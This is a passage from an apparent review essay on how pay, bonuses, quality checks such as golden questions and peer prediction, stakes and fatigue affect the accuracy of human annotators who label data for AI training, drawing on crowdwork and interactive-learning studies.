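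Wallace and colleagues studied self-selection by asking 121 paid and unpaid users of Drafty what would attract them to a task. Each person chose 20 times between two imaginary tasks that differed in pay, length, difficulty and five other features, and the researchers calculated how much weight people gave each feature. Pay mattered most to the paid workers, while unpaid contributors cared most about their impression of the task, such as whether it looked interesting or would help other people.

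The calculation also estimated how much pay people would give up for interesting work. If a boring job at 16 dollars an hour became interesting, paid workers would accept up to 3.23 dollars less, while unpaid contributors would give up the whole 16 dollars. The choices were hypothetical, and even the unpaid contributors had been offered a one-in-four chance of a 25-dollar gift card for answering.

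In both groups, people whose edits to Drafty were all correct gave less weight to pay than the others did. One explanation is that interest in a task makes people careful. Another, which Wallace and colleagues also raise, is that people who know a subject are more likely both to enjoy it and to get it right.

Healthy Gulf's volunteers allow a rare comparison between unpaid people with stronger and weaker ties to a cause. In an optional survey at the end of the task, 91 said they belonged to the charity and 249 said they didn't. Members labelled 307 photographs on average and non-members 195, but both groups were 79.0% accurate. This is only modest evidence against the idea that a stake improves accuracy, because many non-members probably cared about wetlands too, and the people who answered the survey were likely to be keener than those who didn't.

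### Different tasks and tools

Volunteers can often choose what to label as well as whether to take part. Visitors to Drafty could correct just one entry they happened to know. The visitors and the paid workers together made 1,048 edits, so well over half of the visitors changed nothing. Each paid worker was supposed to supply six facts about someone they had probably never heard of.

This freedom to choose questions could create an accuracy gap between two equally careful groups. Suppose everyone knows half the answers and guesses wrongly on the rest. People who can choose their questions will answer the half they know and score 100%, while people who must answer every question will score 50%. An AI company that needs labels for a fixed set of prompts should therefore not expect the accuracy that volunteers reach on questions they choose.

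Volunteers and paid workers also tend to use different versions of a task. On Planet Hunters, the volunteers had a different tutorial and a different way of marking the graphs. Many of Healthy Gulf's volunteers, but none of the paid workers, saw a counter showing how many of the 387 photographs they had done. In Krause and Kizilcec's question task, the rules clearly favored the paid workers, who had no time limit and could revise answers that an automatic check had rated too low. The players had 30 seconds per question, so the difference in rules probably doesn't explain why they did better.

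Differences in how much each person contributes can also distort the comparison. About a quarter of the volunteers in Tsueng and colleagues' project did roughly 80% of the work, so the pooled result mainly describes the keenest volunteers. In a paid group, someone who clicks quickly can produce a large share of the labels and pull the average down. Krause and Kizilcec avoided this by taking the same number of responses from everyone, but they had to exclude people who gave fewer than ten, which removed the players who tried the game and gave up.

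### A randomised comparison

To measure the effect of a stake, researchers would have to recruit people first and then randomly assign who gets one. Suppose a hospital group hires 600 nurses at the same hourly rate to judge pairs of answers from a triage assistant. It tells a random half that their labels will train the assistant for their own wards, and the rest that their labels will train one for a hospital they have no connection with. Both statements would have to be true. If all the nurses judge the same pairs on the same screen, with the same instructions and checks, any difference in accuracy beyond what chance would produce must come from the stake.

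The hospital could test the effect of pay with a second draw that assigns nurses to hourly pay, pay per label or no pay. The nurses would need to apply before learning their terms, as the teachers in Rwanda did. Some of the unpaid nurses would probably leave, and comparing only those who finished would reintroduce self-selection, so the researchers would have to follow up everyone they had assigned, including those who quit.

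Such a trial wouldn't need to be very large. On Krause and Kizilcec's harder task, the paid workers' scores had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. If the nurses' scores varied that much, the trial would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy. If they varied as little as the players' scores, which had a standard deviation of 9 points, about 50 in each group would be enough. This part of the test would need pairs with known right answers, so its result would apply more directly to missed heart attacks than to an assistant's bedside manner.

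The size of the stake also matters, because free-riding among 300 nurses who train one shared assistant might hide an effect that would appear with a sole owner. The hospital could check this by training a separate assistant for each of a few small wards, where every nurse's labels would make a noticeable difference. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues also assigned a stake at random, but it measured how people's behaviour changed, not whether their feedback became more accurate.

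## Experiments on pay, bonuses and quality checks

Nobody seems to have run the nurses' trial, but researchers have often assigned pay at random, mostly on Mechanical Turk. These experiments can show how much care an employer gets by paying people who have no stake, but they can't measure the effect of having one.

### Higher pay

For several years, the usual view was that higher pay increases the amount of work people do but not its quality. This view came from two experiments by Mason and Watts (2009), in which better-paid workers chose to complete more tasks but did no better on each one. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, meaning that people judge what their work is worth by the pay on offer. Better-paid workers therefore valued their work more highly and felt no extra reason to try hard. The method of payment mattered more than the amount. Paying by quota produced better work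 for less money than an equivalent piece rate, and Mao and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on Planet Hunters varied with the payment scheme.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (not the Ho who studied the virtual dog) got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). They planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 workers to find them. After everyone had accepted the job for 50 cents, the researchers randomly assigned each worker no bonus, an extra dollar regardless of performance, or an extra dollar only for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

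Workers offered the conditional bonus and workers given the unconditional dollar both found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. The result for the unconditional dollar seems to contradict Mason and Watts. But the conditional bonus cost less, at 97 cents per worker in total instead of 1.50 dollars, because fewer than half of the workers earned it.

Half the workers in each group were also guaranteed the 50 cents if they found a single mistake, and the first mistake came before the third line. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Fear of having their work rejected apparently improved workers' results about as much as a dollar bonus did, at no cost to the employer.

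Ho and colleagues include this fear in the payoff of a worker who chooses to work at quality q:

$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the effort of working at that quality, valued in money. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose a second reading takes 8 cents' worth of effort, and the worker thinks it raises the chance of acceptance from 90% to 98%. If the job pays 50 cents, the second reading adds an expected 4 cents. If it pays 1.50 dollars, the second reading adds 12 cents, so only the better-paid worker reads twice. Ho and colleagues think this also explains the earlier results. Some of the earlier tasks were easy, and in others the instructions may have shown workers what was good enough, so higher pay gave them no reason to do more.

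The reported averages imply that the unconditional dollar led workers who had the guarantee to find about 1.5 more mistakes. That shouldn't have happened if higher pay works only by making rejection more costly. These workers may not have trusted the guarantee, or they may have wanted to repay a generous employer.

A second experiment tested whether workers do better work out of gratitude for unexpected pay. Ho and colleagues had 800 workers look at 20 pairs of pictures and decide which pairs were identical. One group got 50 cents, one got 1.50 dollars, one got 50 cents and then a surprise dollar, and one got 50 cents plus a dollar for getting at least 80% right. Both groups guaranteed 1.50 dollars did better than the 50-cent group, with no detectable difference between those who got the surprise and those promised the full amount from the start. The group with the conditional bonus did better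 than all the others, so on this task a bonus tied to quality improved accuracy more than the same money paid unconditionally.

### Fourteen incentives compared

Employers can also try appeals, threats and competition. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared 14 incentives with a control group. Over the summer of 2009, they had 2,159 workers answer five questions about a website's features, including its sources of revenue. One group saw a photograph of a researcher, who introduced himself as Aaron and thanked them. Another group received their payment code before doing the work, with a note saying the researchers trusted them to finish it properly. Other groups could bet on their own answers, compete against another worker, or earn a bonus for accuracy.

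Workers who finished got an average of 2.38 of the five questions right, compared with about 1.6 expected from guessing. Only two of the 14 incentives reliably improved results over the control group. One took away 10% of a possible bonus whenever a worker disagreed with the majority. The other, known as Bayesian truth serum, asked workers to predict other people's answers as well as give their own. Workers had a better chance of a bonus if their answers were more common than people had predicted.

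Two of the incentives that failed are close to motives that economists would expect to work. One gave workers a small shared stake by promising their team a bonus if it beat another group. The other promised future jobs to workers who did better than average, which should have made them care about their reputation. Each incentive was tested on only 113 to 167 people, and Shaw and colleagues corrected strictly for testing so many incentives at once, so they could have missed moderate effects.

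The wording of an incentive may have mattered more than the money. Workers offered a 10% bonus for agreeing with the majority did not reliably improve, although they could gain about as much as the others could lose. Shaw and colleagues conclude that making people think about how their peers will answer helps when money also depends on it. This is useful for questions about a website's revenue, but it could do harm with the goldfish poems, because an annotator who thinks about what others will choose may stop reporting which poem they like.

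### The size of the bonus and the pass mark

Ho and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the weak results, that the accuracy and agreement bonuses added only 3 cents to a 30-cent payment. In another round of the proofreading task, they offered 5 cents, 50 cents or a dollar for finding 75% of the mistakes that others found. The 5-cent bonus had no visible effect. Across all the amounts, workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar, with most of the gain coming before the bonus got large.

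This would also explain why *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a bonus affected neither quality nor effort. The smallest bonus in that experiment was 4 cents on a base payment of 1 cent, so every worker could earn at least five times the base payment. The experiment also had no group without a bonus for comparison. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, a higher bonus for the second task increased both effort and quality, and a lower one reduced both. An annotation company that cuts its bonuses halfway through a project may therefore get worse labels than one that paid the lower rate from the start.

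Ho and colleagues also varied the pass mark for the bonus. Workers who had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found did better than workers with no bonus, though the difference for the 25% mark could have been due to chance (p = 0.082). Workers who had to find all of those mistakes did not do reliably better than workers with no bonus, perhaps because some gave up.

One group had to find five mistakes. The article contained 20, so this was in practice the same as the 25% target, but the workers didn't know that. Those with the 25% target found 1.9 more mistakes than those with the target of five. By the reported averages, the workers with the target of five, who knew exactly how many mistakes were enough, did slightly worse than workers with no bonus. The mistakes they found were spread as far down the article as those found by the 25% group, so they didn't just stop reading at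 the fifth. They may have read less closely throughout.

### Tasks that respond to effort

Even a large bonus won't improve accuracy if trying harder makes no difference. Ho and colleagues also had 220 workers transcribe handwriting and 400 transcribe short recordings of people with heavy accents, and offered some of them a dollar for accuracy. The bonus had no clear effect on either task. Workers without it already got 95.2% of the handwriting right, so there was little left to improve. They got only 75.4% of the recordings right, but most people probably either understood a word or didn't, so trying harder wouldn't have helped.

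The tasks differed in whether slower workers did better. Each extra minute a worker spent was associated with 0.42 more spelling mistakes found and 0.17 more picture pairs judged correctly. For handwriting and recordings, slower workers were no more accurate. Ho and colleagues suggest that employers run a small trial on flat pay and compare time with quality before offering a bonus. The comparison is only a guide, because people who take longer may also be more conscientious or more skilled.

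Preference labelling includes tasks where effort is enough and tasks that also require knowledge. An annotator can catch a wrong formula for takings after refunds by spending a few minutes in a spreadsheet, so a bonus could pay for itself. A bonus won't help an annotator who knows nothing about inheritance tax compare two answers about it. A stake in the learner wouldn't help much either, unless it led the annotator to read up on the tax.

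### Telling workers what the task is for

An employer who can't give annotators a stake can still tell them who will benefit. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to label medical images and gave three groups the same task. They told the first group that it was labelling tumour cells to help medical researchers. They didn't tell the other two groups the purpose, and they told one of these that its work would be thrown away. People were more likely to take part when the task was described as more meaningful.

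A good cause can therefore attract workers for free, but people who agree to help aren't necessarily careful. Members of Healthy Gulf labelled more photographs than non-members but were no more accurate. Telling workers about a good cause also doesn't give them anything to gain or lose from the result. Someone labelling tumour cells for a stranger's research may feel better about the work, but wrong labels won't affect their own treatment.

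### Bonuses for preference labels

In all these experiments the researchers could score the work. They had planted the spelling mistakes, and they knew which pictures were identical. A company that buys preference labels usually has no such answer key. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says labels could be validated by checking whether annotators agree with each other or with the designers' own "gold" labels. It also describes striking differences between current training pipelines, whose developers often explain their choices only partly or not at all.

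Both methods work badly for matters of taste. In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator with effort level η agrees with the person checking the work with probability

$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac12\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac12\right)$$

where p is the chance that a careful annotator picks answer A and p_e is the chance that the checker does. (Over many pairs, c is the average.) If both are 73%, as with the rhyming poem, c is only 0.21, so a bonus for agreement mostly rewards luck. The company can look for pairs where c is close to 1, ask annotators to agree with themselves, or find a cleverer way to compare them with one another.

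### Golden questions

Golden questions follow the first approach, and annotators who answer them correctly earn a bonus. Liu and colleagues argue that the answers to these questions must be beyond reasonable dispute, and that the questions must look like all the other items so that annotators treat them the same way.

To find such items cheaply, Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model to estimate the chance that people will prefer each answer in a pair. The pairs with the most one-sided estimates become candidates, and experts can then remove any bad ones. In most of the six preference datasets the researchers tried, the model's predictions matched more than 90% of the recorded labels for the tenth of pairs with the most one-sided estimates.

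They tested the idea with 90 people on Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of answers to risky requests, such as one for help smuggling weapons, and picked the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions. These looked like the rest to 45 people, while the other 45 saw an added line showing which response to select to receive the bonus.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: people who got both golden questions right | People who missed at least one | Gap |
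|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless people somewhat better. But each person had only seven ordinary pairs, so one mistake lowered their score by 14 points, and a four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. One of the explicit questions, in the version that Liu and colleagues print, told people to choose an answer that recommended posting hurtful comments about an ex. Someone who read both answers closely and picked the safer one, as the general instructions required, would have failed that question.

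Liu and colleagues suggest that disguised golden questions may also encourage careful work, but their experiment can't show this. They offered everyone the same bonus, worth half the base payment, for getting both golden questions right. Because there was no comparison group without the offer, the experiment tests how well the questions detect careless people, not whether paying for correct answers makes people more careful.

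Annotators can pass a check based on golden questions without taking much care. Someone who flips a coin will get two questions right a quarter of the time, but will get ten right only about once in 1,000 attempts. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred. They also cite research on annotators who work together to identify golden questions, which is easier if the company shows everyone the same ones.

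Because their answers must be certain, golden questions catch people who aren't reading at all but let through almost everyone who skims. The reward model gave the correct answers to the two disguised questions a probability above 99.99%, which in the Bradley-Terry formula means a gap of at least 9.2 points. In the version of low effort where carelessness shrinks the perceived gap, someone at half effort would still see a gap of 4.6 points and get each question right 99% of the time. The same person would pick the rhyming poem 62% of the time, compared with 73% at full effort.

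### Self-consistency checks

A self-consistency check repeats some pairs later in the batch to see whether people choose the same poem again, so no expert has to decide which poem is better. In the formula for agreement, c becomes 1 − δ, where δ again allows for careful people who sometimes change their answer. If δ is 0.1, c is 0.9, compared with 0.21 for agreement about the poems.

An annotator could pass the repeated-pair check by always clicking on the longer answer, or by recognising the pairs and copying the earlier labels. The company can make copying harder by leaving more time between the two showings, but this also gives honest annotators more time to change their minds.

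Honest people may fail more often than the model allows. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of research in which people answered questions without having a real opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the question. This is common with questions about values. Somebody who has never thought about whether a joke about a politician is harmful may read it carefully twice and give two different answers. With a bonus for consistency, that person would lose money or learn to remember their first answer.

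Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback leaned in particular directions rather than being random. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A company that drops everyone who fails a self-consistency check could therefore change what its model learns about harm. That could be an improvement if the people who failed were careless, but it could also remove the views of people who found the questions difficult for good reasons.

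### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts payment by agreement and Bayesian truth serum among its older forms. Paying for agreement alone is flawed because two annotators who always click on the left-hand answer agree every time and collect the full bonus.

A method called Correlated Agreement removes this advantage. For two annotators, a simple version works as follows.

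1. The company picks one pair of answers that both have judged. If they chose the same side, each gains a point.
2. It then picks one pair that only the first annotator has judged and a different pair that only the second has. If they chose the same side on these, each loses a point.

Suppose every pair is like the goldfish poems, with 73% of people preferring one answer, and the company shuffles which answer appears on the left. Two careful annotators agree 61% of the time on a shared pair and 50% of the time on unrelated pairs, so each gains 0.11 points on average. If both always click on the left, they agree 100% of the time on shared and unrelated pairs alike, so they gain nothing. An annotator who flips a coin also gains nothing on average.

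The company has to pay about 95 cents a point to make it worthwhile for an annotator to put in 10 cents' worth of care. For pairs where 98% of people prefer the same answer, about 22 cents a point is enough. As with golden questions, it costs the most to ensure care on close calls.

Annotators don't have to understand this arithmetic for it to work. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) considers people who start with no idea how to answer and gradually do more of whatever has paid well. It proves that, for questions with two possible answers, certain kinds of learners all end up answering truthfully under Correlated Agreement. But annotators would need to see their rewards often enough to learn from them, and a crowdworker who leaves after an afternoon may not.

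The method can still fail if annotators share a lazy rule. If two people always choose the longer answer, they agree on every shared pair but on only half of the unrelated ones, because the longer answer can be on either side. Each gains 0.5 points a pair, or about 47 cents, while two careful people gain 10 cents each. If the longer answer is usually also the popular one, a person using the rule earns well even when everyone else is careful.

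Field evidence that such payments improve accuracy is promising, but there is little of it. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* tested only the wording of Bayesian truth serum and did not use the method's way of weighting answers in its results. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested a related bonus called peer truth serum, which corrected biases that many workers shared and raised accuracy by up to 80%. The bonus was for tasks where the researchers could measure accuracy.

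Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, are trying to design a peer payment specifically for preference labels. Their model lets annotators choose both how hard to work and whether to tell the truth. They want the payment to have three properties:

- *Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility.* As the name suggests, annotators should not be able to settle into a stable habit of answering without looking. Plain agreement fails this test, since nobody gains by being the only person who stops clicking on the left.
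- *ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility.* In the usual sense of the term, honesty should be each annotator's best choice as long as the others are honest.
- *Effort competitiveness.* Taking care should presumably pay at least as well as saving the effort.

Manyika and colleagues propose a method called Acyclic Peer Agreement. They "hope to prove" that it has all three properties but have not yet done so.

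An annotator who pastes every pair into a chatbot could probably pass all three kinds of check. The chatbot's choices would mostly match the labels a reward model predicts with the most confidence, would usually stay the same when a pair is repeated, and would resemble those of other annotators who also used a chatbot.

### All-or-nothing and proportional bonuses

Once a company has chosen a check, it has to decide how to turn the result into money. An all-or-nothing bonus pays a fixed sum to annotators who pass at least k of n checked items. A proportional bonus pays a little more for every item passed. Liu and colleagues compare each with an ideal in which the company can see η directly and pay for exactly the effort it wants. As n grows, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to

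$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}\,n\log n}} \;\text{ (all-or-nothing)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mathcal{I}\,n} \;\text{ (proportional)}$$

where 𝓘, the Fisher information, measures how much one checked item reveals about effort. If the company checks 400 items instead of 100, the shortfall falls to 25% of its former size with a proportional bonus, but only to about 44% with an all-or-nothing one. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract of any kind can improve faster than the proportional one does.

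The all-or-nothing bonus improves slowly because annotators respond to more accurate checks by reducing their effort closer to the level needed to pass. Suppose the company uses self-consistency checks with δ at 0.1 and pays the bonus for 85% agreement. An annotator needs an effort level of 0.78 to reach 85% on average. With 100 checked items, luck affects the result a lot, so a cautious annotator might work at 0.9 for about a 97% chance of the bonus. With 1,000 items, an effort level of 0.82 gives almost the same chance.

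The company can raise the pass mark to get back the effort it wants. But annotators will still aim just above the new mark, and some who did everything expected of them will narrowly fail through bad luck. Annotators who dislike risk want extra pay for that chance of failing, and this extra pay accounts for most of the shortfall. A proportional bonus has no pass mark, so an unlucky item costs the annotator only a few cents, and luck averages out as the number of items grows.

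The result depends on annotators being able to adjust their effort by small amounts. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that if people can choose only among a few fixed levels, such as careful and careless, the all-or-nothing bonus is the best kind and its shortfall shrinks exponentially. In their paper on golden questions, they extend the slower rate to a wider range of checks, but they see an advantage in a pass mark because it gives the company clearer control over the effort it gets. The behavior of the workers who had to find exactly five spelling mistakes is some evidence that people respond to a pass mark they can see. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of bonus on people who label preferences.

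The choice of check can matter more than the choice of contract. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week and would need an extra 10 cents a pair to label them carefully. The company checks 100 of the pairs and pays a bonus for each percentage point above 50%, the expected score from coin flips. With self-consistency checks, the bonus must be about 2.22 dollars a point to make care worthwhile, and a careful annotator earns about 100 dollars, give or take 5 dollars due to chance. With checks of agreement about goldfish poems, the bonus must be about 9.45 dollars a point, and a careful annotator still earns about 100 dollars, but give or take 46 dollars.

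Neither contract can make up for a check that measures the wrong thing. Someone who always clicks on the longer answer repeats every label, so they score 100% and earn $111 from the self-consistency bonus, $11 more than the careful annotator.

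## Fatigue and falling participation

An annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week may start skimming by late afternoon. As the hours pass, people may give fewer judgements, judge less accurately, or drift in their standards, so that an answer they would have called rude in the morning seems only blunt by the afternoon.

### Telling the changes apart

Researchers measure participation by counting how many judgements people give per hundred opportunities. They also have to track who has left. If ten people each give 50 judgements in the first ten minutes and five of them then go home, the total for the next ten minutes halves even if the other five keep the same pace.

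An employer can measure accuracy by spreading golden questions, which have known answers, evenly through the session. Each annotator should see the items in a different random order. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy caused by a hard batch at the end would look like fatigue.

Drifting standards are harder to detect, but repeated items can help. Suppose a company repeats some pairs within the first hour, others within the last hour, and shows a third set once in each hour. If an annotator's labels match 95% of the time within the first hour and 80% within the last, the annotator has become less careful. If they match 95% of the time within each hour but only 80% between the two, the annotator is as consistent as before but judges differently. Someone who starts choosing the longer answer after lunch would also produce this second pattern, so the company also needs golden questions in which the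 longer answer is wrong.

### Trainers who go quiet

People who train a learner often give plenty of feedback at first but very little later. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues studied this in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) with 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72. Each visitor trained a character in a version of Super Mario Bros for up to 15 minutes, pressing one key for good actions and another for bad ones. They usually trained alongside family or friends, and could leave early.

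The character learned through TAMER, an algorithm that predicts how much the trainer will approve of each action and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It learns only when the trainer gives feedback.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The first group just used the keys to train the character. The researchers told the second group that their facial expressions would train it too, although only the keys did. The third group saw a leaderboard with the scores of the others in the room, and the fourth got both the leaderboard and the message about faces.

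In all four groups, feedback rose early and then fell sharply. The leaderboard groups tended to give more feedback during the first 1,000 actions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their characters played better in the end, especially those with the best trainers. The message about faces had little effect on how often people pressed the keys.

The researchers hoped that a learner could eventually read the faces of people who had tired of pressing keys. A neural network classified feedback as positive or negative from two seconds of video around each keypress. It was right 66% of the time for people who used only the keys and 78% for those who also had both the leaderboard and the message, compared with about 50% for random guesses. But the test covered only moments when people pressed a key, and people who have stopped pressing keys may also have stopped smiling and frowning.

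### Tired, or nothing left to correct

Trainers may give less feedback because they are tired or bored, or because the learner is doing well. People who taught the scripted virtual dog, for example, rewarded it less as it improved. If trainers give less feedback only because the learner is doing well, they should give more again when it gets worse.

At the museum, the characters' scores dipped in the middle of training. Li and colleagues noticed that many trainers first taught the character to run to the right, which earned the most points, and then moved on to harder behaviour that earned none, such as picking up mushrooms. These trainers still had plenty to correct, yet feedback kept falling. This is weak evidence for tiredness or boredom, because group averages can't show whether the trainers who gave less feedback were those whose characters were doing badly.

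Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, tested the explanations more directly with students who trained a TAMER program to play Tetris. They told 27 students that the program was learning from them, and 30 that they were only critiquing a recording. The researchers mainly predicted that those who knew they were teaching would cut back sharply once the program played reasonably well. But the two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their programs learned about equally well. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" in feedback by more than four to one. However, the researchers had told students to press a key whenever the program made a good or bad move, which kept feedback high in both groups and may have hidden a difference.

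In a second experiment, researchers asked students to give feedback only when they felt it was necessary. One group's program was designed to choose worse moves when feedback became rare. Another group's program also chose worse moves, but the timing depended on a different student's feedback. The last group's program always chose the move it rated best.

The three groups did not differ reliably in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at the 36 students whose programs had learned to play well, because a bad move is noticeable only when a program usually plays well. Among these students, the program that reacted to a lack of feedback got somewhat more feedback than the one that always played its best, but the difference could have been due to chance (p < 0.1). Across all the students, the programs designed to sometimes choose worse moves also learned less. Choosing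 worse moves to get a trainer's attention therefore seems a poor strategy. The results only slightly support the idea that trainers give less feedback because they have nothing to correct.

The kind of feedback people give may also affect how long they continue. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) had 20 students help a simulated car climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth to gain speed. Ten evaluated the car's last action, and ten advised it to go left or right next. The advisers helped on more than twice as many steps as the evaluators (p = 0.037) and were about twice as accurate.

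Timing probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. If a "no" arrives half a second late, the program applies it to the wrong action, but "left" is usually still good advice a moment later.

The advisers also responded to a larger share of the car's steps, though this could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues call the difference significant, but only because they set the threshold at 0.1146, the exact p-value of another of their results.

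The students stopped giving feedback either when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired of helping, and the study can't separate the two reasons. Exhaustion is unlikely, because they gave feedback on only about nine steps on average.

### Progress displays and leaderboards

If fatigue alone made trainers stop giving feedback, showing them a graph shouldn't keep them going. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) let 51 people train a Tetris program over the internet as often as they liked for seven days. Some saw a bar chart of the program's past scores, others saw a chart of its uncertainty about each move, and a control group saw neither.

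| Display | Training time, compared with control | Feedback, compared with control | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| Past scores | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 1.3 | 3.9 | 645 |

Both displays kept people training for longer. The group that gave the most feedback had the worst-performing programs, though the differences in the programs' final play could have been due to chance. The uncertainty bar shrank whenever someone had given feedback on similar positions, whether or not that feedback was right. Li and colleagues suspect that trainers tried to shrink the bar rather than improve the program's play. These volunteers were unpaid, but the display seems to have had much the same effect as flat pay per label.

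Competition helped more in an earlier experiment with 85 Facebook users than it did at the museum. Li, Hung and colleagues found in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (2014) that people who saw a leaderboard trained for longer, gave more feedback and produced better Tetris-playing programs than people who didn't. Some of them also got Facebook notifications about their ranking while they were away. The notifications raised the average training time further but lowered the median, so a few enthusiasts probably account for the increase.

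It is unclear whether the notifications improved the programs' play. The researchers found no further improvement in 2014, but Li, Whiteson and colleagues concluded in *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (2017) that there was one.

The museum visitors had a single session of at most 15 minutes, while the Facebook users could return whenever they liked. A leaderboard may therefore work mainly by bringing people back, rather than by making them give feedback faster.

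### Paid annotators over ten weeks

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a large fall in agreement between paid text annotators. The researchers hired three students, all native Setswana speakers, at their university's hourly rate. After a short training round, each student labelled the same seven batches of about 500 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

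The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means that two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. More than half of the fall came between the fourth and fifth batches.

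The students' typical time between labels also fell, from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But most of the speed-up came early, while agreement was still high, and the students spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about. An employer who checked only for fast workers would therefore have missed the decline in agreement.

Abdulmumin and colleagues see signs that two of the students had gone on "autopilot", because they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because longer runs could reflect a change in standards rather than less care. The final dataset is about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, and labels in those proportions would form runs averaging 1.6 tweets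 in a random order. If a student came to label 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would be about 1.9 even if the student read every tweet carefully.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. Students working at the same time might also have discussed the tweets, even though they couldn't see each other's labels on the platform. If they did, the kappa of 0.98 may be too high, rather than the 0.65 too low.

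Long hours probably didn't cause the fall. At nine seconds a tweet, a batch of 500 takes about an hour and a quarter, and the students spread the last batch over a month. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh ran into the end of the semester. The students may have been tired from their studies, lost interest, or forgotten how they had settled earlier borderline cases. Repeating some tweets from the first batch in the last would have helped distinguish carelessness from changed standards.

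Some projects schedule breaks to prevent fatigue. The annotators for *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of 3,000 Bangla memes, worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes. The project also set a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes a day, because annotators in a trial phase said they found sarcasm and offensiveness harder to judge beyond that number. Their reports are evidence of when people feel tired, but they don't show how much the breaks helped accuracy.

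Researchers who simulate annotation need to specify how much fatigue lowers performance, and sometimes they assume a figure. In an example from *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), an annotator's performance worsens by 2% at each fatigue threshold during the day. The study treats 50 labels as a reasonable point for fatigue to begin. Both figures are plausible, but they were assumed for the simulation, not measured in real annotators.

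### Stopping and carrying on

Tiredness makes careful work harder for everyone, but people with a stake have less reason to keep working carelessly. Volunteers who can no longer concentrate gain nothing from adding random labels, and may harm a project they care about, so they are better off stopping. Annotators paid by the label can take less care and keep earning. Those paid by the hour can slow down instead, unless a task timer prevents it.

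This difference could make volunteers seem more resistant to fatigue than they are. Suppose everyone gets 95% of their first 100 labels right and 75% of the rest. Volunteers who stop at 100 will average 95% accuracy, while paid workers who continue to 300 will average about 82%. Both groups tire at the same rate, so the 13-point gap comes entirely from when they stopped.

There is little evidence that having a stake in the learner keeps people alert. The students in Knox and colleagues' study gave no more feedback when they believed that the program was learning from them, but they had nothing to lose if it played Tetris badly. The score displays and leaderboards did keep people going, but probably through pride, rivalry or the pleasure of seeing progress. A shopkeeper with a tax return to file has a stronger reason to keep checking formulas late into the evening, but may still miss more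 mistakes than in the morning.

The freedom to stop can also leave the learner with less feedback. The owner of a household robot may correct it often for a week, then stop correcting it even when it puts cups in the wrong cupboard. An AI company that needs labels for rare or tedious cases can't count on volunteers to provide them. Based on the accuracy figures above, it could raise paid workers' accuracy from 82% to 95% by giving three people 100 items each instead of giving one person 300, but each would then need other work to make up a day's pay.

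## Working conditions and quality in the paid annotation industry

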